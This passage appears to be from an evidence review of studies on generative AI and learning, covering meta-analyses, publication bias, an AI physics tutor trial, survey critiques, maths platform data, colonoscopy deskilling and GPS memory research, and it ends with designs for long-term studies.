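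Whether students could use AI in the exam also made a large difference in a preregistered review of programming courses. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found ten studies of exam performance with 1,069 participants. In three of the studies, the AI group could use AI in the exam, and the average g was 0.76. In the other seven, it was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The average across all ten was 0.14, which is a poor estimate for either kind of exam. None of the other features Maier and colleagues examined, such as course length or the students' level of education, explained any of the variation.

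Assisted tests are less common in the general reviews, so they can't account for most of the reported gains there. Lawson and colleagues examined 63 comparisons from Deng's review. In 48 of them, researchers measured performance directly instead of asking students how much they thought they had learned, and in seven of those 48, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the test. If those seven had an average effect of 1.5 and all 48 averaged 0.70, the other 41 would still average 0.56. In those 41 comparisons, where the test was unassisted, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in two.

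### Groups that were taught differently

Many of those 27 positive results may have little to do with ChatGPT itself. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the two groups in each comparison had comparable teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time to learn. Only one of the 27 clearly met all three conditions. Eleven clearly failed at least one, and the papers describing the other 15 didn't give enough detail to tell.

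Across all of Deng's review, Lawson and colleagues found 19 comparisons with clearly different teaching methods, and in 18 of these the difference in teaching gave the ChatGPT group an advantage. For example, one group might solve problems with ChatGPT's help while the other had no help. If the first group then learns more, the reason could be ChatGPT itself or simply having help, in which case a textbook or a classmate might have worked as well.

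Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT in Education*, using a smaller sample of Deng's studies. They checked whether each study described exactly what the ChatGPT group did, described what the control group did, and used a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority did all three.

This criticism may matter less to a school deciding whether to add ChatGPT to its lessons. If its teachers have no time to give extra feedback, the school may not care whether a gain comes from the chatbot itself or from the feedback it gives. But the school would still need to know how ChatGPT compares with other ways of providing feedback, and it can't learn that from studies whose control groups got no feedback.

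The results of Strohmaier and colleagues' review of mathematics learning fit this explanation. They update the review every two months, and the November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average g was 0.68 when both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, and its true average effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a moderate gain. AI therefore seems to help most when added to ordinary teaching, perhaps because students get extra support or because teachers help them use AI well.

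### Small studies and missing ones

Tang and colleagues' results follow the pattern that publication bias would produce. Studies with up to 100 people, which made up 42 of the 52, had an average effect of roughly 1.4, and the ten larger ones averaged roughly 0.5. (These are simple averages of the subgroup figures in the preprint, which divides the studies into four sizes and finds no significant difference among them.)

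Tang and colleagues also ran Egger's test, which fits a line through the studies' effects and their standard errors. The test was significant, meaning that less precise studies tended to report larger effects. Extending the line to a standard error of zero gives an estimate for an infinitely large study, which was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −1.09 to 0.41. Small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer supervision by teachers, so −0.34 is not a reliable estimate of the true effect. But it gives good reason to doubt the 1.193, and only the 1.193 appears in the abstract.

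Six days after Wang and Fan's paper appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues (2025) published *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, which reanalyzed the same data with a more formal adjustment for publication bias. After the adjustment, the effects were much smaller and the evidence for any benefit disappeared.

Bartoš and other colleagues then combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. After adjustment, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.000 to 0.323. Effects in individual settings could plausibly range from −1.52 to 1.91. They included older kinds of educational AI as well as chatbots, but the results did not differ substantially between studies published before and after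 2023.

Strohmaier and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence of publication bias in mathematics, using statistical software based on Bartoš's methods. Their average of 0.52 is also close to the average in the earlier mathematics review. They may have had better data, since they included preprints under review and left out studies with implausible or contradictory numbers unless the studies' researchers could explain them. But the test could also have missed some bias, because there were only 37 studies and they differed so much.

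The reviews give little support to another common explanation, that the studies are short and students may work harder while a tool is new. In mathematics, the estimated effect was 0.39 for one hour of use and rose by 0.14 with each doubling of the time. Neither Tang nor Maier found a significant difference by duration. However, few studies followed students for more than a couple of months, so these results can't show what happens over years.

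Finally, many reviews combine unlike outcomes, as Gong and Yang did for the Google effect. The 22-study mathematics review includes anxiety, motivation and confidence along with test scores. The tests may also be narrow. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* found that only 12% of the studies it examined used standardised achievement tests and 10% used real-life outcomes such as course grades. A test written by the researchers may closely match what the AI group practised.

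These problems are widespread. O'Neill (2026) audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims, according to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

### A tutor that outperformed a physics class

Some large gains come from much better experiments. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with live classes in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. They were randomly assigned to use the tutor at home or go to class in the first week, and they swapped in the second. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The peer-reviewed version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), also reports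 that they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

The control condition was unusually strong. In the classes, students worked on problems with help from experienced instructors, and Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". Because each student tried both methods, differences in ability between the groups can't explain the result.

The tutor also differed greatly from a plain chatbot, which will usually give a full solution when asked. Kestin and colleagues wrote a sequence of questions for each lesson and put correct, step-by-step solutions in the tutor's instructions, so it did not have to work out the physics itself. They instructed it to reveal one step at a time, keep its replies short and let students attempt each step before moving on. Students got immediate feedback and could work at their own pace.

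The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey had some of the same features, yet its users did no better in the exam than students without AI. One likely reason is that the Turkish students used the chatbot only for practice after a lesson from their teacher, while the Harvard tutor taught material that was new to the students. Kestin and colleagues recommend using such a tutor to introduce material before class, so that teachers can spend class time on harder problems and projects.

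The Harvard trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, and it did not show how much students remembered months later. Students used the tutor alone at home, so its design wasn't the only difference from the class. Nobody in the trial used a plain chatbot, so the trial can't show which features of the tutor mattered.

### What still doesn't fit

The reviews and the trials contradict each other less than they seem to, because they often made different comparisons and both can be right about what they measured. A student can score higher with a chatbot and lower without it, and a class can benefit from extra AI feedback while students who copy answers from a chatbot fall behind. In programming, Maier and colleagues separated exams taken with AI from exams taken without it, and the gain disappeared on the exams without AI.

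It is still unclear how much of the remaining gain is real. Strohmaier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.35 in the 12 mathematics studies that randomly assigned individual students, with a credible interval from 0.05 to 0.67. That is the most encouraging average in these reviews, because it comes from randomised trials alone. But the review analysed 13 study features without including whether students could use AI during the test, so some of the gain might depend on having the tool. The average was 0.72 in studies with a delayed test, which suggests that gains can last, but the whole review had only three such studies.

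The tutor's design may also matter less than the Harvard and Turkish trials suggest. In the mathematics review, AI tools that researchers had adapted for teaching had an average effect of 0.51, and unadapted ones had 0.54. If plain chatbots harm learning by giving away answers, the unadapted tools should have done worse. Teachers in those studies may have kept students from simply copying, or the unadapted tools may have been compared with weaker alternatives, but the averages don't show which.

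More reviews of the same material are unlikely to help, because there are still few good studies. Stanford University's *Understanding the Evidence Base on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) examined over 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect.

The claim that ChatGPT generally produces large learning gains is *not supported*, because most of the studies behind it did not separate the effect of ChatGPT from other differences in teaching or testing. The narrower claim that some uses of AI improve learning is *supported but limited*. The trials at Harvard and Middlebury both found gains, but they used different tools and tasks, and each result comes from a single team.

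## Is there evidence that long use weakens thinking or skill?

There is no good evidence so far that years of using AI weaken people's general ability to think. The surveys cited for this claim asked AI users to rate their own habits on a single occasion. Records of what people do are more informative and give some reason for concern. Since ChatGPT appeared, American students have spent much less time on maths problems that a chatbot can easily solve, and they may know less of that material. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their experienced doctors found fewer growths when working without it, though a later Norwegian study found no decline.

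Almost all the evidence about months or years of use comes from observational studies. Researchers in these studies don't control who uses the tool, so users and non-users may have differed from the start.

### What AI users report about themselves

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and found that those who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores. The paper refers to the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a standard test with 25 multiple-choice and 25 open questions. But in the questionnaire in the appendix, all eight critical thinking questions are self-ratings rather than problems to solve, such as how often people compare several sources or how confident they are of recognising fake news. Someone who is bad at spotting fake news but confident of being good at it would get a high score on that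 last question.

The questions on cognitive offloading cover how often people use Google, whether they keep reminders on a phone and whether technology has made information faster to find, so they have little to do with AI. The sample was also unusual, since 48% of participants had a doctorate.

Gerlich's paper gives two different sets of correlations for the same three measures, without explanation.

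| Pair of measures | Correlation matrix | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The journal corrected a different error in September 2025. According to Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), the paper had printed the same table twice, once for critical thinking and once for how often people do things that need deep concentration. The replacement table for deep concentration still has the same education figures as the critical thinking table. Those figures were probably copied into the critical thinking table from the wrong analysis, because the replacement table fits the spread of answers about deep concentration reported in the paper. The critical thinking table is also supposed to show how critical thinking differs with AI use, but it has no row for AI use. Gerlich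 states that the correction does not affect the conclusions. The correction leaves the correlations unchanged, so the two sets still conflict.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about particular tasks instead of general habits, and collected 936 examples of AI use at work. Workers with more confidence in AI tended to report less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more (Campus Technology, 2025). Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted towards checking the AI's output, fitting it into the work and overseeing the task.

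These answers are about effort rather than ability, and the paper's subtitle refers only to "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". A worker who asks a chatbot to reformat a list has little to think critically about, and may still think carefully about a contract an hour later. Everyone in the survey used AI at least once a week, so there was no comparison with non-users.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined habits that might outlast a single task, surveying 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated how much they trusted and used AI in their courses, how much they reflected on their work, how strongly they needed to understand it and how critically they thought. In the statistical model, students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher rated their reflection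 0.66 standard deviations lower, their critical thinking 0.41 lower and their need for understanding 0.21 lower.

The first of these is a strong association, but the survey took seven to ten minutes and did not test anyone's thinking. Some of the figures are also wrong. The estimate for need for understanding is −0.21, but its confidence interval is given as 0.09 to 0.34, probably because the interval's minus signs are missing. Another estimate, −0.39, lies outside its own interval of −0.54 to −0.45.

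Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens students' habits and so makes them rely on AI even more. They surveyed each student only once, so their data can't show whether such a cycle develops over time. They say in their limitations that they report "associations rather than causation".

### Why the surveys can't show what came first

Like the earlier survey of Chinese college students, these surveys cannot show whether heavy AI use makes people less reflective or whether people who are less reflective use AI more. Some heavy users may also rate their own thinking lower because they have read that AI use is bad for them.

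Gerlich used mediation analysis, as did Choudhuri and colleagues. This is the method that Kelly and Risko applied to time spent studying. Gerlich found that offloading accounted for −0.25 of a total effect of −0.42, or about 60%, and took this as support for the view that AI use leads to offloading, which then reduces critical thinking. But the researcher has to choose the order of events before doing the calculation, and the opposite order can fit the data just as well.

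Gerlich's summary correlations can be used to check this. If X leads to M and M leads to Y, the part of the association that runs through M is:

r(XM) × [r(MY) − r(XM) × r(XY)] / [1 − r(XM)²]

Here r(XM) is the correlation between X and M, and so on. For the order that Gerlich proposes, from AI use to offloading to critical thinking:

0.72 × [−0.75 + 0.72 × 0.68] / [1 − 0.72²] ≈ −0.39

That is 57% of the total correlation of −0.68. For the reverse order, in which people who think less critically offload more and therefore use more AI:

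−0.75 × [0.72 − 0.75 × 0.68] / [1 − 0.75²] ≈ −0.36

That is 53% of the total, so the two orders do about equally well. With the other set of correlations, offloading accounts for 38% in Gerlich's order and 83% in the reverse order. The method can't show which order is right, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the reverse order is correct.

The claim that using AI weakens critical thinking is *preliminary*. The surveys do show that many heavy users describe themselves as less reflective.

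### Maths problems before and after ChatGPT

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, did not have to rely on self-ratings. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, covering 3.2 million learning interactions from the fifth grade to college algebra. (Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there.)

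Rismanchian and colleagues measured how far the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because students must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become faster at maths, or the platform had changed, the time spent should have fallen for both kinds of problem.

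| Students | Change in relative time on word problems over 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time spent on graph problems stayed stable. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall in time spent on word problems didn't continue an earlier trend. The pattern by age also makes sense, because older students do more of their work unsupervised.

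Another check compared supervised and unsupervised students. More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS as a placement test to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it at home and others under supervision at a test centre. In 12.2 million answers, the relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% among unsupervised students and did not change detectably among supervised ones. Supervised students can't easily use a chatbot. If students had learned to solve word problems faster by themselves, they should have been faster under supervision too. The difference between the groups is strong evidence that many students were using AI, although the researchers never observed anyone doing so.

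The evidence that students also learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to questions that the supervised placement test assigned regardless of how a student was doing. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same 11 quarters (p = 0.037), but the confidence interval for that fall is wide, from 2% to 44%.

A 25% fall in the odds is smaller than it sounds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so students who get 80% of the problems right have odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd reports that scores on supervised word problems fell from about 80% to 60% and describes this as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds, but such a fall would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

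Among unsupervised students, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, while scores fell under supervision. These changes could have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both. Students who copy answers from a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not they have learned less, so the rise is weak evidence of why supervised scores fell.

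Pandemic schooling is one possible reason for the fall. FutureEd notes that scores on graph problems did not decline, which counts against a general loss of maths skills. But word problems also require reading, so disrupted schooling may have affected them more. The placement data begin in the third quarter of 2020, so they include no tests taken before the pandemic. The students tested in 2025 had spent more of their school years under its effects than those tested in 2020. Rismanchian and colleagues found no sign that scores on word and graph problems were already diverging before ChatGPT, but with about 300 answers per quarter they could easily have missed a gradual change.

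The kinds of students who took the supervised test may also have changed, for instance if colleges began supervising more students because they suspected cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the study-time data and the placement data come from different populations, so nobody knows whether the students who hurried through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

The study compares different students in different years, so even if AI is the cause, it could show that recent students never learned some of the material, but not deskilling, the loss of an ability they once had. The claim that chatbots have reduced what students know at this scale is *preliminary*, though it is consistent with the Turkish trial and others that found lower scores after practice with AI.

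PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* by Stromberg, Lei and Wu, that tracked 26,811 students in Chinese secondary schools for 30 months. When students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, the time they spent on homework fell by about a third, and their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, exam scores fell by as much as 24%, and the full loss on entrance exams appeared only after about two years.

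Students took up AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those who had not. This controls for lasting differences between students, such as ability or family background, but not for changes that happen at the same time as adoption. For example, a student who loses interest in school may start using AI for homework, and both may lower their exam results. Students also seem to have reported their own AI use. The study is still better evidence than a single survey, because it has exam results from before and after students started using AI. However, it covers one county in central China, and school exams measure knowledge of the curriculum, not thinking in general.

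### Doctors who had got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates have a lower risk of later cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, these systems raised detection by about eight percentage points.

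Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced it. The clinics began using AI at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial called ACCEPT, and used it only on randomly chosen days.

| Without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
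|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The first difference, of 6.0 percentage points, was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the difference in adenomas per examination was not (p = 0.071). Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, although they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

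The ACCEPT trial randomised which later days had AI, but this comparison was between earlier and later examinations, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have affected the result. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59, against 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Patients' reasons for having the examination also differed between the two periods, and were unknown for more than a third of patients. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists gradual trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. It found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

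Results from the days with AI make it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (Awesome Capital, 2025), a blog's copy of a news summary, reports that examinations with AI did not find adenomas significantly more often than examinations before AI was introduced. If AI normally adds about eight percentage points to the detection rate, that result is weaker than expected. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. But the result would also fit doctors looking less carefully and relying on AI to make up the difference.

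The word "deskilling" may be wrong even if AI did cause the decline. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also kept practising without AI, which was off for almost half of the later examinations (648 of 1,382). They seem unlikely to have lost a skill through lack of practice in three months. They might have searched less thoroughly because they had come to expect the system to catch what they missed. Similarly, people make less effort in a memory test when they expect to have their notes, and usually recover when they know they won't have them.

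A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly by taking the AI away. (Mori was also one of Budzyń's co-authors.) It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

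| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate decline is still possible. In the Polish study, the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two intervals overlap, and the difference between the studies could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.1).

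The Norwegian study also had no control group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues counted larger polyps, so they would not have noticed if doctors had begun missing small adenomas. They also used a different AI system from the one in Poland.

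Two other findings suggest that AI may help doctors learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later independent work compared with training without it, but the study included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". The claim that using AI makes doctors worse at unassisted colonoscopy is *preliminary*, and the evidence since the Polish study has mostly pointed the other way.

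If the claim is true, it also affects trials of the AI. In a trial like ACCEPT, the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others. If they become less careful on the days without it, the comparison group does worse and the AI seems more beneficial than it is.

### Satellite navigation and ageing

Older technologies have been in use long enough to have long-term effects. Rismanchian and colleagues write that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought no loss of knowledge like the one reported in their paper, but cite no study for this. Satellite navigation is a closer test of deskilling, because people once had to find their own way and many now rarely do.

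Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives and tested how well they could navigate virtual environments without it. Those who had used GPS more did worse. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

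The follow-up is valuable because it measured the same people twice, but it included only 13 people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look large. The true correlation would need to be at least about 0.7 for the study to have the usual 80% power. Dahmani and Bohbot call the result preliminary.

"Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation" argues that satellite navigation caused the decline in spatial memory, since thinking they had a poor sense of direction was not why the heavier users relied on it. That makes it less likely that a poor sense of direction led to the heavier use, but people can misjudge their sense of direction. Someone whose spatial memory is beginning to fail may also start using the device more without noticing why. The claim that satellite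 navigation weakens spatial memory is *preliminary*.

Studies of older adults link technology use to less cognitive decline, rather than more. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50 to test whether a lifetime of technology use harms the mind ("digital dementia") or helps preserve it. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and in studies that followed people over time, their rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. These differences remained after adjustment for education, income and health.

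But people need a working memory and some patience to use a computer, and those in the early stages of dementia may give it up years before a diagnosis. Suppose technology has no effect, and 200 of 1,000 older people have an early decline that nobody has noticed. Of these 200, 30% use the internet, compared with 60% of the other 800. Over the next five years, doctors diagnose impairment in half of the declining group and 5% of the rest.

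| Invented example | Internet users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Already declining at the start | 60 | 140 |
| Healthy at the start | 480 | 320 |
| Diagnosed within five years | 54 (10%) | 86 (19%) |

The users have 52% lower odds of a diagnosis, close to Benge and Scullin's figure, even though using the internet did not protect them. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for people's health and test scores at the start, as many of these studies did. But adjustment can miss a decline that nobody has noticed, because such a decline is hard to measure. Benge and Scullin accept that causation could run in both directions.

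People's earlier health and habits can therefore make technology look either harmful or beneficial. If a tool requires some ability to use, like a computer for an 80-year-old, its users will tend to be healthier than non-users. If it mainly spares people a task they find hard or dull, like satellite navigation or a homework chatbot, more of its users may already have been weak in that skill.

The two bodies of research don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Someone could lose the habit of finding their way around a city while the internet keeps them reading and in touch with friends. Few of the older adults in these studies could have used chatbots for long, if at all. The claim that ordinary digital technology causes general cognitive decline is *not supported*, and the claim that it protects against decline is *preliminary*.

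### What a convincing long-term study would need

A study of lasting effects would have to test how well people work without AI before they start using it and again over several years. The tests should include tasks that people hand over to AI and tasks that they don't. Anyone whose skill declines should practice without AI for a few weeks and then be tested again. A quick recovery would mean they had only been out of practice.

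The researchers would also need to know what people did with the tool. *What the submission does not show* (2026), a paper about students' mathematical work with chatbots, points out that most studies infer offloading from finished work, test scores or surveys instead of observing the work as it happens. Records of people's conversations with a chatbot could show whether they asked for an answer or an explanation, which self-reports of total use can't show.

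Finding a fair comparison group is the hardest part, but a school district or group of hospitals that plans to introduce an AI system in stages could choose the order by lottery. The schools or hospitals still waiting for the system would then be a fair comparison, at least for that system. Researchers could also randomly choose some people to receive training or encouragement to work without AI, then compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they followed the advice.

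Such a study would need many people, because slow effects are likely to be small at first. By the earlier rule, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,600 people in each group. Testing everyone at the start reduces the number, because part of the variation in the final scores is then predictable:

n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here r is the correlation between people's first and last scores. If r is 0.8, about 580 people per group are enough. If 30% drop out, the study has to start with about 820 per group, and it needs more if it randomizes whole schools or hospitals instead of individuals.

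No study under way seems to combine these features. The Chinese study comes closest in length, and the Norwegian study comes closest in method because it tested the same people before and after a period of using AI. The ACCEPT trial is continuing, but according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, it is meant to test whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it. To measure deskilling as well, the trial would need a comparison with doctors who have never used the system.
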